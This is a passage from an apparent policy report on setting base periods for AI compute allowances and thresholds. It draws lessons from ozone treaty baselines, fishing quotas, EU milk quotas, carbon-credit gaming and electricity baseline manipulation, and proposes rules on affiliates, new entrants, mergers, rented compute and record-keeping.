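The additions in the last two rows allow for substitutes. Under the formula in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex C*, a country that used 2 units of HCFCs and 100 units of CFCs in 1989 had an HCFC base of 4.8 units. A base set only by past HCFC use would have left the country few HCFCs to replace its CFCs. For AI, a similar formula could help a developer that is moving from one kind of computing to another, such as from pre-training to reinforcement learning, if the two had separate limits.

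Governments chose many of the developing countries' base years in advance. In 1987, the treaty set 1995 to 1997 as the base period for CFCs, which gave countries up to ten years to increase their use beforehand. The ceiling of 0.3 kilograms per person limited how much they could gain by doing so, but the HFC formula has no such ceiling.

EPA's *Montreal Adjustment* shows that the earlier schedule for HCFCs would have frozen developing countries' use at its 2015 level until 2040. In 2007 governments replaced this with a freeze in 2013 at the average of 2009 and 2010, followed by cuts. If a country's use grew by 10 per cent a year, its 2015 level would be almost 70 per cent above that average. If use quadrupled every year, the 2015 level would be more than 1,600 times the average.

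The base years for HFCs were among the main disputes before governments agreed the Kigali Amendment in October 2016. The Ozone Secretariat's negotiating text that year set out rival proposals for base periods and freeze dates, and India had asked for a base period of 2028 to 2030. The final text, in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024), divides developing countries into two groups. Most, including China, use 2020 to 2022 as their base period and froze their HFC consumption in 2024. India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states use 2024 to 2026 and will freeze theirs in 2028.

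China's emissions of fluorinated gases, the group that includes HFCs, had been growing for years before its base period. iGDP's *F-Gases Reduction Efforts and Perspectives in China* (2024) reports that they rose by 127 per cent between 2005 and 2018, or about 6.5 per cent a year. This growth shows how much a later base period can add to a country's allowance even if nobody manipulates the figures. Most of it came before the Kigali agreement, so it is not evidence that companies were trying to raise the base.

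The resulting limit was loose. *China's HFC emissions exceed 20 per cent of global total*, by the Australian trade body VASA, puts China's HFC consumption in 2023 at 85 per cent of its limit, so China could increase its use by almost 18 per cent and still comply. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, makes the same criticism in *China's emissions of climate-harming refrigerants*. Some of the spare room probably comes from the 65 per cent addition for HCFCs rather than the choice of years.

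A stricter base might have prevented an agreement. The Ozone Secretariat projects that the Kigali schedule will avoid emissions of more than 80 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent by 2050, compared with a scenario in which HFC emissions nearly triple. Countries that are behind in AI might similarly refuse a treaty based on today's compute. If negotiators offered these countries a future base period, the treaty would need a ceiling like the one for CFCs, because a few years of growth in compute could make the original limit meaningless.

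### Halibut and sablefish: each owner's best years

In the early 1990s, anyone with a boat could join Alaska's halibut fishery, and crews raced to catch as much as possible before the season closed, sometimes after a single day. The US government replaced this system with individual quotas, which took effect in 1995. NOAA Fisheries' *Pacific Halibut and Sablefish Individual Fishing Quota (IFQ) Program in Alaska* calls the scheme the largest of its kind in the country.

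The sablefish and halibut rules used one period to decide who qualified for quota and a longer one to decide how much they received. Under eCFR's *§ 679.40 Sablefish and halibut QS*, a person qualified by having owned or leased a boat that landed either species in 1988, 1989 or 1990. Officials then added up the person's landings in their best five years, chosen from 1984 to 1990 for halibut and from 1985 to 1990 for sablefish.

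The North Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Final Supplemental Environmental Impact Statement* (1992) explains these choices. The council, which designed the scheme, started the period early enough to reflect long dependence on the fishery. It ended the period in 1990 because counting 1991 would have encouraged owners to fish harder for a larger quota. It ignored each owner's worst years partly to help people who had lost a boat, fallen ill or suffered from the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989. The council hoped this simple rule would replace many individual appeals.

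Dropping bad years also favours owners with uneven landings over those who landed the same total more steadily. Suppose one owner landed 50 tonnes of halibut in each of the seven years, and another landed nothing for two years and then 70 tonnes in each of the other five. Both landed 350 tonnes in total, but the first owner's best five years add up to 250 tonnes and the second's to 350, so the second receives 40 per cent more quota.

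The council expected this to move quota from the most consistent large operators to smaller and less regular ones. It estimated that 5,484 boat owners would receive halibut quota, although no more than 3,883 had taken part in any one year. Owners with at least 200,000 pounds of the two species caught 50 to 56 per cent of the annual total between 1985 and 1990, but owners with quotas of that size would receive only about 45 per cent of the total quota.

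As with the US air-pollution baselines, choosing the best years would barely help a fast-growing AI developer. A more relevant rule is that officials credited a leased boat's catch to the person who leased it, not the owner. By the same reasoning, compute that a developer rents from a cloud company should count towards the developer's base.

The long delay between the base period and the final rule led to a lawsuit. Congress had told officials to consider "present participation" in the fishery, but the government did not issue the rule until November 1993. One plaintiff had fished for halibut in 1975, from 1977 to 1987, and again in 1992, but not in the three qualifying years, and so received nothing. In *Alliance Against IFQs v. Brown* (1996), the Ninth Circuit upheld the rule because counting later years would have rewarded speculative fishing. It warned that the delay had "pushed the limits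 of reasonableness". The government had caused some of the delay by missing several legal deadlines.

The same court later accepted an even older base when it upheld 2013 quotas for Pacific whiting that depended on catches before 2003 and fish processing before 2004, according to ELR's *Pacific Dawn LLC v. Pritzker* (2016). A ten-year-old base may be tolerable in a fishery, but it may not suit AI, because several of today's leading developers did not exist ten years ago.

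Alaska's scheme does avoid one problem with old base periods. An owner's past catch determines a share, and officials multiply that share by a new catch limit every year:

annual quota = annual catch limit × owner's share ÷ all shares

An owner with 2 per cent of the shares can catch 20 tonnes when the limit is 1,000 tonnes and 30 tonnes when it is 1,500. Owners can also carry forward up to 10 per cent of a year's quota, and if they catch up to 10 per cent too much, officials deduct the excess from the next year's quota. These limits are close to the previous section's suggestion of borrowing no more than a tenth of the next year's compute allowance.

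### Milk: farmers with an empty base year

In 1984 the European Community, which later became part of the EU, began to charge farmers a heavy levy on milk above an individual quota. Governments could base quotas on deliveries in 1981, 1982 or 1983, and the Netherlands chose 1983.

This choice of base year did not account for an earlier policy. Since 1977 the Community had been paying farmers to stop selling milk for several years, because Europe produced too much. A Dutch farmer named J. Mulder agreed in 1979 to deliver no milk for five years under this scheme. When he wanted to start again in 1984, the authorities gave him no quota because he had delivered no milk in the base year. *Historic Tax Case-law of the Court of Justice of the European Union* describes this as penalising him for complying with an earlier Community policy.

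Mulder won his case at the European Court of Justice in April 1988. The court explained in a later judgment that farmers who voluntarily stop production cannot expect to return under the old conditions or to escape new market rules. But the Community had encouraged these farmers to stop for a limited time, so it could not exclude them for stopping.

The Community took three more years to settle on a replacement:

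- In March 1989 it created special quotas equal to 60 per cent of what the farmers had previously delivered. Hansard records that more than 400 farmers had approached the British government after the Mulder ruling, and that the scheme involved 600,000 tonnes of new quota.
- In 1990 the court rejected the 60 per cent limit. In the European Court of Justice's *Case C-189/89* (1990), it also rejected a cut-off date that excluded farmers whose agreements had ended partway through the base year.
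- In 1991 the Community offered more generous quotas. A German couple whose case reached the European Court of Justice received 85 per cent of their earlier quantity.

In 1992 the European Court of Justice also held the Community liable for losses that farmers suffered while it excluded them completely, but not for losses caused by the 60 per cent rule, although that rule was unlawful too.

The European Court of Justice was much less sympathetic to farmers whose low figures had other causes. The rules let a farmer use a different year if an exceptional event, such as a cattle disease, had reduced production. In *Case 113/88*, the court refused to let such a farmer choose between that remedy and a second formula, which was 1981 deliveries plus 1 per cent. In *Case C-177/90* (1992), it held that a farmer who had started deliveries during the base year could not insist on a different base year.

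An AI developer could be in Mulder's position if it paused training at a government's request or under a safety commitment. A later scheme based on that year would give the largest allowances to competitors that had kept training. Drafters could prevent this by excluding such pauses from the base period, as the Acid Rain Program does with long shutdowns. Without this exclusion, developers that expect a future allowance scheme have a reason to refuse any pause.

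### Historical emissions and the lifetime measure

Each of these base periods lasted a few years at most. The closest precedent for a lifetime total is the dispute over whether countries should be responsible for all the carbon dioxide they have ever emitted.

A country's share of emissions depends heavily on the period counted. The US has produced about a quarter of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement since 1850, but it produces only about an eighth of current annual emissions. China has produced about 15 per cent of the historical total and produces almost a third of current emissions. A scheme that grandfathers allowances therefore favours China if the base is one recent year, and a scheme that deducts past emissions from a country's fair share favours it even more.

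During the Kyoto negotiations in 1997, Brazil proposed dividing emission cuts among developed countries according to how much each had contributed to global warming, counting emissions since the nineteenth century. Governments sent the idea for further study and used 1990 as the base year instead. Researchers in China and India, among others, have since proposed giving everyone an equal share of cumulative emissions. No climate treaty has adopted either approach, and under the Paris Agreement of 2015 each country sets its own target.

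Under an equal cumulative share, two countries with the same population are entitled to the same total of past and future emissions. Suppose one has already emitted 300 units and the other 100, and the remaining emissions budget is 200. The total is 600 units, so each country is entitled to 300. The first has used its whole share, and the second receives all 200 remaining units. If negotiators count only the last 30 years, when the countries emitted 120 and 90 units, the total is 410 and each is entitled to 205. The first country then receives 85 of the remaining units and the second 115.

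Supporters of historical responsibility point out that carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so old emissions still cause warming. Early industrial countries also became rich partly by emitting it. Opponents reply that few people knew of the danger before the late twentieth century and that most early emitters are dead. Historical records are also uncertain, particularly for deforestation, and borders have changed. Some people suggest counting from 1990, when governments could no longer claim ignorance, but this leaves out roughly half of all fossil-fuel emissions.

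The starting date matters much less for compute, and changing it would hardly affect the result unless growth slowed sharply. If annual use has grown by a constant factor g for a long time, the share of the lifetime total that is more than n years old is g⁻ⁿ. At 2 per cent annual growth, half the total is more than 35 years old. At fourfold annual growth, only 0.1 per cent is more than five years old.

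Past compute is also a weaker guide to present effects than past emissions are. A tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 1950 causes about as much warming today as a recent one. But at the rate of progress that Barnett cites, an operation performed three years ago contributed roughly a twenty-seventh as much to a model's ability as one performed today. Early developers have gained customers, money and experience that newcomers lack, so the moral argument about benefits could still apply, but cumulative compute would measure those advantages badly because most of it is recent.

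### Why old base years fail for compute

Regulators in these cases could use fairly old figures because the quantities changed slowly. The table shows the gap between the middle of each base period and the first year of limits. The last two columns show how much a quantity would grow over that gap if it rose 3 per cent a year and if it quadrupled every year.

| Scheme | Base period | First limits | Gap in years | Growth at 3% a year | Growth at fourfold a year |
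|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk in the Netherlands | 1983 | 1984 | 1 | 1.03 times | 4 times |
| CFCs, developed countries | 1986 | 1989 | 3 | 1.09 times | 64 times |
| EU carbon market, 2021–25 | 2014–18 | 2021 | 5 | 1.16 times | 1,024 times |
| HFCs, most developed countries | 2011–13 | 2019 | 7 | 1.23 times | 16,384 times |
| Halibut | 1984–90 | 1995 | 8 | 1.27 times | 65,536 times |
| Acid Rain Program | 1985–87 | 1995 | 9 | 1.30 times | 262,144 times |

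The largest figures are not forecasts, because compute could not grow fourfold a year for nine years. But even a three-year gap like the one for CFCs, which was among the shortest, would cause the problem described in the previous section for a 2026 base year and a 2029 law.

Alaska's method of fixing shares instead of amounts solves part of this problem. A regulator could give a developer 20 per cent of total compute and let the total rise each year, so the developer's allowance would grow even if its base period was several years old.

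Shares become outdated too, though more slowly. Suppose two developers use equal amounts of compute and so receive equal allowances, but without a scheme one's use would grow fourfold a year and the other's threefold. After three years, the first would be using 2.4 times as much as the second without the scheme, but their allowances would still be equal. Fish quotas could stay based on pre-1991 catches for decades partly because owners could trade them. As the previous section explained, AI developers may be unwilling to sell to a close competitor, so a compute scheme would depend more on its regulator to update the shares.

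## Strategic behaviour, new entrants, mergers and missing records

Once companies know which period a regulator will measure, they can change what they do during it. A developer that expects an allowance based on its compute use wants a high figure, while one close to a threshold wants a low figure, so allowances and thresholds need different protections.

### When using more now earns more later

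Suppose a government announces that each developer's allowance next year will equal 80 per cent of its compute use this year. A unit of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $7 million to rent, and developers expect allowances to sell for $5 million a unit. Each extra unit that a developer uses this year then earns it 0.8 of an allowance, worth $4 million, which reduces the unit's net cost to about $3 million.

Suppose also that the developer's first unit is worth about $17 million to it and each further unit is worth $0.1 million less. It would normally stop at 100 units, where one more is worth the $7 million it costs. With the promised allowances, it continues to 140. The extra 40 units are worth $5 million each on average but cost $7 million each, so the developer loses $80 million on them but gains 32 more allowances, worth $160 million in total.

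If every developer increases its compute use by 40 per cent and the regulator divides a fixed total in proportion to use, no developer gets a larger allowance. They have all wasted compute, but any developer that had not increased its use would have received a smaller share.

In practice, inflating the count could be much cheaper, because a developer that owns its chips, or rents them by the year, pays for them even when they are idle. Running pointless calculations on them then costs little more than the electricity. If an H100 and its supporting equipment draw 1.4 kilowatts, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 10 million kilowatt-hours. At 7 cents each, that costs $0.7 million, a tenth of the rental cost.

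Regularly updating the base period also discourages developers from saving compute. Economists call this the ratchet effect, a term that comes from Soviet factories, where planners raised a manager's target after a good year, so managers learnt to hold back output. Suppose a developer with an allowance of 100 units finds a way to do the same work with 70. Under a fixed base, it can sell 30 units every year at $5 million each, which brings in $750 million over five years. If the regulator resets the allowance each year to the previous year's use, the developer can sell 30 units only once, for $150 million.

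*Impact of the allowance allocation on prices and efficiency* (Neuhoff, Grubb and Keats, 2005) contrasts fixed and updated baselines in emissions trading. Most US schemes allocated allowances for up to thirty years from a fixed historical baseline. The EU allocated them first for three years and then for five, and the prospect of a new baseline each time created perverse incentives.

### When updating does no harm

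Updating the base does not always increase use. Böhringer and Lange's *On the Design of Optimal Grandfathering Schemes for Emission Allowances* models two periods in which firms know that their choices in the first affect their allowances in the second. In this model, the effect of updating depends on whether the market is closed, with a fixed total and its own price, or open to a larger market that sets the price.

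Suppose, for example, that a regulator issues 90 tradable compute allowances in each of two years. After the cost of chips, the first unit of compute is worth about $10 million to each of two developers. Each further unit is worth $0.1 million less than the last to the larger developer and $0.2 million less to the smaller one, so without a cap they would use 100 and 50 units. With a fixed past base, the allowance price settles at $4 million, and the larger developer wants 60 units and the smaller one 30.

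Now suppose that each unit used in year one also earns a year-two allowance worth $4 million. In a closed market, the developers bid the year-one price up to $8 million. After they subtract the value of the future allowance, a unit still costs $4 million, so they use the same amounts as before. In an open market, the price stays at $4 million and the future allowance cancels it out, so both developers use as much as they would without a cap.

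| Base period and market | Year-one price | Larger developer | Smaller developer | Total use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed past base | $4 million | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Updated base, closed market | $8 million | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Updated base, open market | $4 million | 100 | 50 | 150 |

Böhringer and Lange conclude that in an open market, the best scheme must not depend on what each firm did in the first period. In a closed market with a fixed number of firms, a continually updated base can be fully efficient. *Emissions trading with updated grandfathering*, a Statistics Norway paper, extends the closed-market result, finding that updating also does not change firms' incentives to enter or leave. The total value of the free allowances to existing firms also stays the same, because higher prices make up for the shorter time for which each firm receives them.

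This result gives limited reassurance about compute. It holds only if the cap already applies during the base period, so it does not cover a future base year before the cap starts. It also assumes that developers trade with close rivals. And a national scheme would not be closed if developers could move training to data centres abroad.

A fixed past base removes the incentive to inflate use, but at fourfold annual growth it soon becomes far too low. Developers would expect the government to revise it eventually and might increase their use before then. A published schedule for replacing free allowances with auctions, as suggested earlier, gives them less reason to do so.

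### Factories that made waste for credits

Some of the best evidence of such behaviour comes from the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), a UN scheme under the Kyoto Protocol. It gave factories in developing countries carbon credits for destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that is a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. Destroying one tonne earned 11,700 credits, which sold for far more than the destruction cost.

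To discourage factories from making extra waste, the rules limited credits using two figures from a base period. These were the factory's highest yearly output of HCFC-22 and its lowest ratio of waste to product, with the ratio capped at 3 per cent.

The base period ended in 2004, but the UN had announced the programme in 2003 (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016, *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*), so managers had at least a year to raise their figures. According to the CDM Executive Board's *Executive summary of Methodology Panel Report on HFC-23 Issues (AM0001)*, 14 of 19 factories had their highest output in the last year of the base period. The expert panel did not find this conclusive, because demand was growing and some factories had switched from making CFCs to making HCFC-22.

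Munnings and colleagues estimated the effect for 12 factories by projecting their 2002 output forward at expected growth rates. The factories received 9 to 14 per cent more credits under their actual base figures than they would have under the projected ones, depending on the growth rate assumed. Faster growth than expected could explain some of the difference.

Factories' behaviour after the base period is stronger evidence, because the same factory can be compared with and without the incentive. Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010) drew on 163 monitoring reports from the 19 registered projects. One Chinese factory made a steady 15 to 20 tonnes of HCFC-22 a day until it reached its yearly limit for credits. It then cut or stopped production, and started again on 1 May, the first day of its next crediting year. Two factories had much lower waste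 ratios in periods when they could not claim credits. Schneider's *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (2011) reports the same pattern, but it also draws on registered projects, so it does not independently confirm the finding.

The UN panel accepted that these cases were real but noted that other factories behaved differently. Some might also have scheduled their annual maintenance for after they reached the limit.

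The scheme may still have done little net harm. In the central estimate by Munnings and colleagues, factories received credits for 5,926 tonnes of HFC-23 that they would not have emitted without the scheme, but destroyed 5,941 tonnes without receiving credits. The uncredited destruction arose largely because their base figures stayed fixed while output would have grown. Under other growth assumptions, the net result ranges from credits for about 8,000 tonnes too many to credits for 34,000 tonnes too few. If a regulator divides a fixed total of compute, growth cannot offset inflated claims in this way, because one developer's inflated share always reduces its competitors' allowances.

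Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* describes a more extreme case in Russia, under a different Kyoto programme. At one factory, waste of another greenhouse gas, sulphur hexafluoride, rose from 2 to 16.9 per cent of useful output once the factory could earn credits. Researchers estimated that Russian factories received 28 to 33 million excess credits.

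The UN later cut the maximum waste ratio under the CDM rules from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. Munnings and colleagues think the simplest solution is not to announce future schemes while firms can still manipulate their base figures.

### Paper mills with inflated baselines

A short base period is especially easy to manipulate. In the 2000s, New England's electricity grid operator paid large customers to use less power than their baseline at times of high demand. For a new participant, it measured the baseline over just five business days.

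*Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), from the US federal energy regulator FERC, describes how a paper mill in Rumford, Maine, used this rule. The mill normally generated almost all its own electricity. During the five days that set its baseline, it generated less and bought power from the grid, which cost an extra $120,000. When it returned to normal generation, its grid use appeared to have fallen sharply from the baseline. Over about six months, the mill received $2.8 million for reductions that never happened.

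The mill admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied fraud. FERC set a penalty of $10 million on top of repayment, but accepted about $3 million in all because the mill was bankrupt. The Portland Press Herald's *Long-running dispute over regional energy market settled* (2020) reports that the mill's consultant and his firm agreed to pay $1.475 million.

The grid operator meant the baseline to correct itself, so each day it combined the old baseline with the customer's latest consumption. But it left out any day on which it had accepted the customer's offer to cut power, so a customer could freeze a high baseline by offering cuts at a low price every day.

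According to FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013), another Maine mill, Lincoln Paper and Tissue, did this. It asked Constellation, the electricity supplier that had enrolled it in the scheme, to confirm that accepted daily offers would freeze its baseline. It then made offers on almost every working day for six months, and its baseline fell only from 19.4 to 17.7 megawatts. The mill had spent about $10,000 on extra power during the first five days and received $379,000. FERC found that it had manipulated the market and assessed a $5 million penalty.

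A compute regulator should therefore be careful about letting developers exclude particular months from a rolling base. It should also avoid short base periods, because inflating use by half for one month takes a twelfth as much extra compute as doing so for a year. A longer average helps less when growth is fast. If a developer uses 16, 64 and 256 units of compute in three successive years, the last year makes up 76 per cent of the total, so only that year is worth inflating.

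The best protection against strategic behaviour is a base period that ends before the government announces the scheme, and preferably before it consults the industry. If negotiators insist on a future base period, a ceiling like the one for CFCs would limit the gain from such behaviour.

### Staying below a threshold

A run that spans the new year can stay under a calendar-year threshold, as shown earlier, and the Chinese factory's restart on 1 May shows that managers plan around such dates. A rolling window has no fixed start date to plan around. A developer can still wait for an old run to leave the window before starting another, but waiting actually reduces the compute it uses in any 12-month period.

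A developer could also divide its work among several companies. The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, addresses this by counting the revenue and AI spending of a developer "together with its affiliates". If a parent company and its two subsidiaries each spend $400 million on AI over 36 months, their total of $1.2 billion exceeds the bill's $1 billion threshold for a large developer.

However, the bill defines an affiliate as a company that controls, is controlled by, or is under common control with another "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a subsidiary that the parent owns directly, which is the most common arrangement. US laws usually avoid this problem by covering both direct and indirect control. The bill's list of definitions also does not define control, so it is unclear whether a large minority investor counts as an affiliate.

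The affiliate rule covers spending but not compute. The size test matters only if a single "entity" has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and its sister company continues the training with 4 × 10²⁵. The model's total is 1.2 × 10²⁶, but neither company has exceeded 10²⁶ on its own. The bill should combine affiliates' compute as well as their spending.

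Affiliate rules do not cover unrelated companies that share the cost of a model. A drafter could treat everyone who jointly plans and pays for a training run as one developer for that run. Another approach comes from US banking law, which requires banks to report cash transactions above $10,000 and makes it a crime to split a transaction to avoid the report. A similar rule for compute would cover arrangements that nobody foresaw, but a regulator would have to prove that the developer intended to avoid regulation.

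Other developers might stop just below the limit. British firms bunch below the VAT threshold, and several HFC-23 factories produced almost exactly the amount eligible for credits. A developer that limits a run to 9.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP complies with a 10²⁶ threshold, but its model will be almost as capable as one just above it. The regulator may not know which side of the threshold the model is on, since the European Commission accepts compute estimates with an error of up to 30 per cent.

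Drafters can reduce the incentive to stop just below a threshold by adding duties in steps as compute increases. A developer might have to report any run above 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, keep detailed records above 7 × 10²⁵ and meet the full requirements above 10²⁶. The reports would also show the regulator whether runs were clustering just below 10²⁶.

### Developers founded after the base period

A developer that did not exist during the base period has no history on which to base an allowance. The HFC-23 scheme excluded new factories. Under a decision by the UNFCCC (2005), the UN climate body, a factory without three years of operation between 2000 and 2004 counted as entirely new, and new production could not earn credits. This prevented anyone from building a factory just to earn credits from its waste. But a similar rule for compute allowances would protect existing developers from competition.

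The EU Emissions Trading System sets allowances aside for new entrants. For 2013 to 2020, this reserve was 5 per cent of all allowances. New factories received free allowances based on their capacity and a standard rate of use, and existing factories could also draw on the reserve if they expanded substantially. Since 2021, a new factory's free allowances have been based on its output in its first full calendar year of operation.

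A 5 per cent reserve would be too small for AI. In the earlier example of three firms sharing 160 units, it would hold only 8, but the newcomer was already using 60. A 20 per cent reserve would hold 32 units, close to the 30 that the newcomer would get if every firm had to halve its use. The regulator could auction whatever newcomers did not claim.

Using a newcomer's first full year as its base would also encourage it to inflate its compute use that year. Capacity is harder to inflate because chips are expensive. A newcomer with 20,000 H100 chips running at 40 per cent utilisation could use about 25 units of compute in a year. If existing developers' allowances covered half of their use, the same share would give the newcomer 12.5 units.

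An existing developer could pose as a new entrant by moving its next project into a new subsidiary, then claim allowances from the reserve as well as its own. Affiliate rules should therefore apply to the reserve and also exclude companies that took over most of an existing developer's chips or models.

### Mergers and staff who leave

When two developers merge, adding their past use together works for a single base year and for an average over the same fixed years, but not for every reference period. In the table, one developer was large in the first year and the other in the second.

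| | Year one | Year two | Best year | Two-year average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 100 | 20 | 100 | 60 |
| Developer B | 20 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Sum of the separate results | | | 200 | 120 |
| Merged company | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |

Under a best-year rule, the merger would reduce the combined base from 200 units to 120, and a company with several divisions could gain by splitting up. A lifetime average can also shrink in a merger. If a ten-year-old company has used 300 units and a one-year-old company has used 60, they average 30 and 60 units a year separately. The merged company averages 36 if the regulator counts from the older company's founding. A base that uses the same calendar years for everyone gives companies no reason to merge or split.

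The FRONTIER Act does not make clear whether a newly bought company's earlier spending counts towards the buyer's 36-month total. If a developer that has spent $600 million buys one that has spent $500 million, it could pass the $1 billion threshold immediately or only after further spending, depending on the interpretation. Counting the earlier spending makes more sense, because the buyer now owns the models that the money produced.

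If a company sells part of its business, a regulator could assign its history of compute use according to who gets the chips or who gets the models. If the history is used to set an allowance, dividing it in proportion to the chips would let both the seller and the buyer continue their work. If it counts towards a threshold meant to control dangerous models, the buyer should take on the history of any model it acquires, and the seller should also keep that history if it keeps a copy of the model.

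When staff leave to found a new company, they take their knowledge with them, but the company's lifetime compute total starts at zero. This would have been true of Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. A regulator could not realistically measure how much of a former employer's compute contributed to what the founders knew, so it can only treat such a company as new. This weakens the case for using lifetime compute as a measure of a developer's abilities.

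A large company can also hire most of a smaller company's staff and license its technology without buying the company, as Microsoft did with Inflection AI in 2024. The smaller company then keeps a compute history that it may no longer need, and no affiliate rule connects the two companies. A regulator could treat such a deal as a transfer if both staff and models move.

### Lost years

A fire, a failed power connection or a chip shortage can make a developer's compute use unusually low in its base year. The US sulphur dioxide programme left long shutdowns out of its baselines, and Europe's milk quotas let farmers hit by cattle disease use a different year. A compute scheme could let a developer replace a year in which it lost a large share of its capacity for at least four months.

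The replacement figure for a lost year should account for growth. Suppose a developer used 10 units in the first year, lost the second to a fire and used 160 in the third. The average of the first and third years is 85 units. But if its use had grown by the same factor each year, it would have used 40 in the second, the square root of 10 × 160. Using 85 would give it an allowance for work it would probably never have done.

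No adjustment is needed for a chip shortage that affected every developer equally, because their shares would not change. A developer has a better claim to an adjustment if it could not get chips because its supplier went bankrupt, or if it paused training at a government's request, as the dairy farmer Mulder paused his deliveries.

Hardship rules tend to raise the total, because companies apply after bad years but never after unusually good ones. If successful claims add 10 units to base figures totalling 100, the regulator must either issue more allowances or cut everyone's by about 9 per cent. Setting aside a small reserve for such claims makes their effect on the total visible in advance. Applicants should have to show evidence from outside the company, such as an insurance claim or the electricity meter. Otherwise a developer could exclude any year it liked and keep an inflated base,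 as the Lincoln mill did.

### Rented compute

If a developer rents 100 units of compute from a cloud company, those units should count only for the developer, which decides what the chips run. Otherwise both companies could claim the 100 units, and other developers would get smaller shares. Alaska's fishing quotas applied the same rule to leased boats. If the developer sublets 40 units to someone else, those units should count for the subtenant.

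Renting can also conceal the size of a run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal for cloud companies to track each customer's accumulated chip-hours and give a warning when the total reaches set fractions of a threshold. But a developer could use 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP by renting 3 × 10²⁵ from each of four companies, and each company would see less than a third of a 10²⁶ threshold. A regulator would have to collect the four figures and match them to one customer, including its affiliates.

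The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warns that developers can also rent data centres in other jurisdictions to get around checks based on where the hardware is. A national rule should count compute that a developer rents abroad, although the regulator may have no power to demand the foreign provider's records.

### Reconstructing past compute

Invoices usually show how many chips a developer used in a past year, how fast the chips were and how long they ran. Companies keep invoices for years for tax purposes. Utilisation is harder to recover because the developer may have deleted the technical logs needed to work it out.

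Without those logs, an invoice for 5 million H100-hours could mean 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 20 per cent utilisation or 1.1 × 10²⁵ at 60 per cent, so the developer could be well below the European threshold or just above it. The UN panel on HFC-23 found a related weakness in the factories' records, because nothing in the rules stopped a factory from measuring its waste gas several times and reporting the result it preferred. A compute rule should therefore prescribe one method for estimating utilisation.

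Company reports are still the main source of compute figures. The table draws on *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* to list evidence that could support or contradict them.

| Evidence | What it could confirm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | Type and number of chips, and hours of use | Cover one provider at a time and miss a developer's own machines |
| Electricity meters | Rough level of activity at a site | Cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing |
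| Software that classifies workloads | Whether chips were training AI, with 95 per cent accuracy in tests | Nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate disguise |
| Counters on existing chips | Operations performed | Designed for debugging, and accessible through the chip's own software |
| New tamper-resistant meters on chips | Operations performed | No working prototypes |

Billing records and electricity meters are the only items in the table likely to help much with past years. The others depend on data that someone recorded at the time. New on-chip meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If chipmakers began in 2027, the meters could not cover most of the industry until about 2032 to 2035, so they cannot help in choosing a base period now.

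The UN Scientific Advisory Board also lists audits and whistleblower protection among the ways to check developers' claims. These may be the best way to investigate older years, since former employees may remember a large run after its logs are gone. But older years are still harder to check, because memories fade, chips get replaced and companies close. Epoch AI's two estimates of OpenAI's capacity also differed much more for 2024 than for 2025.

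For an allowance, a regulator could avoid the utilisation problem by multiplying chip-hours by each chip's peak speed. Five million H100-hours would count the same whether the chips were busy or not. The regulator could check most of the figure against invoices, and developers would gain nothing by running pointless calculations on idle chips. However, developers would lose some credit for using their chips efficiently, and the regulator would have to specify a number format, because an H100's peak speed roughly doubles with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers.

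Developers can most easily manipulate their compute use in the years with the best records, because a government that orders them to start keeping detailed logs also hints that those years may later serve as a base period. An order to preserve existing invoices, logs and electricity bills avoids this risk, because developers can't change how much compute they have already used.
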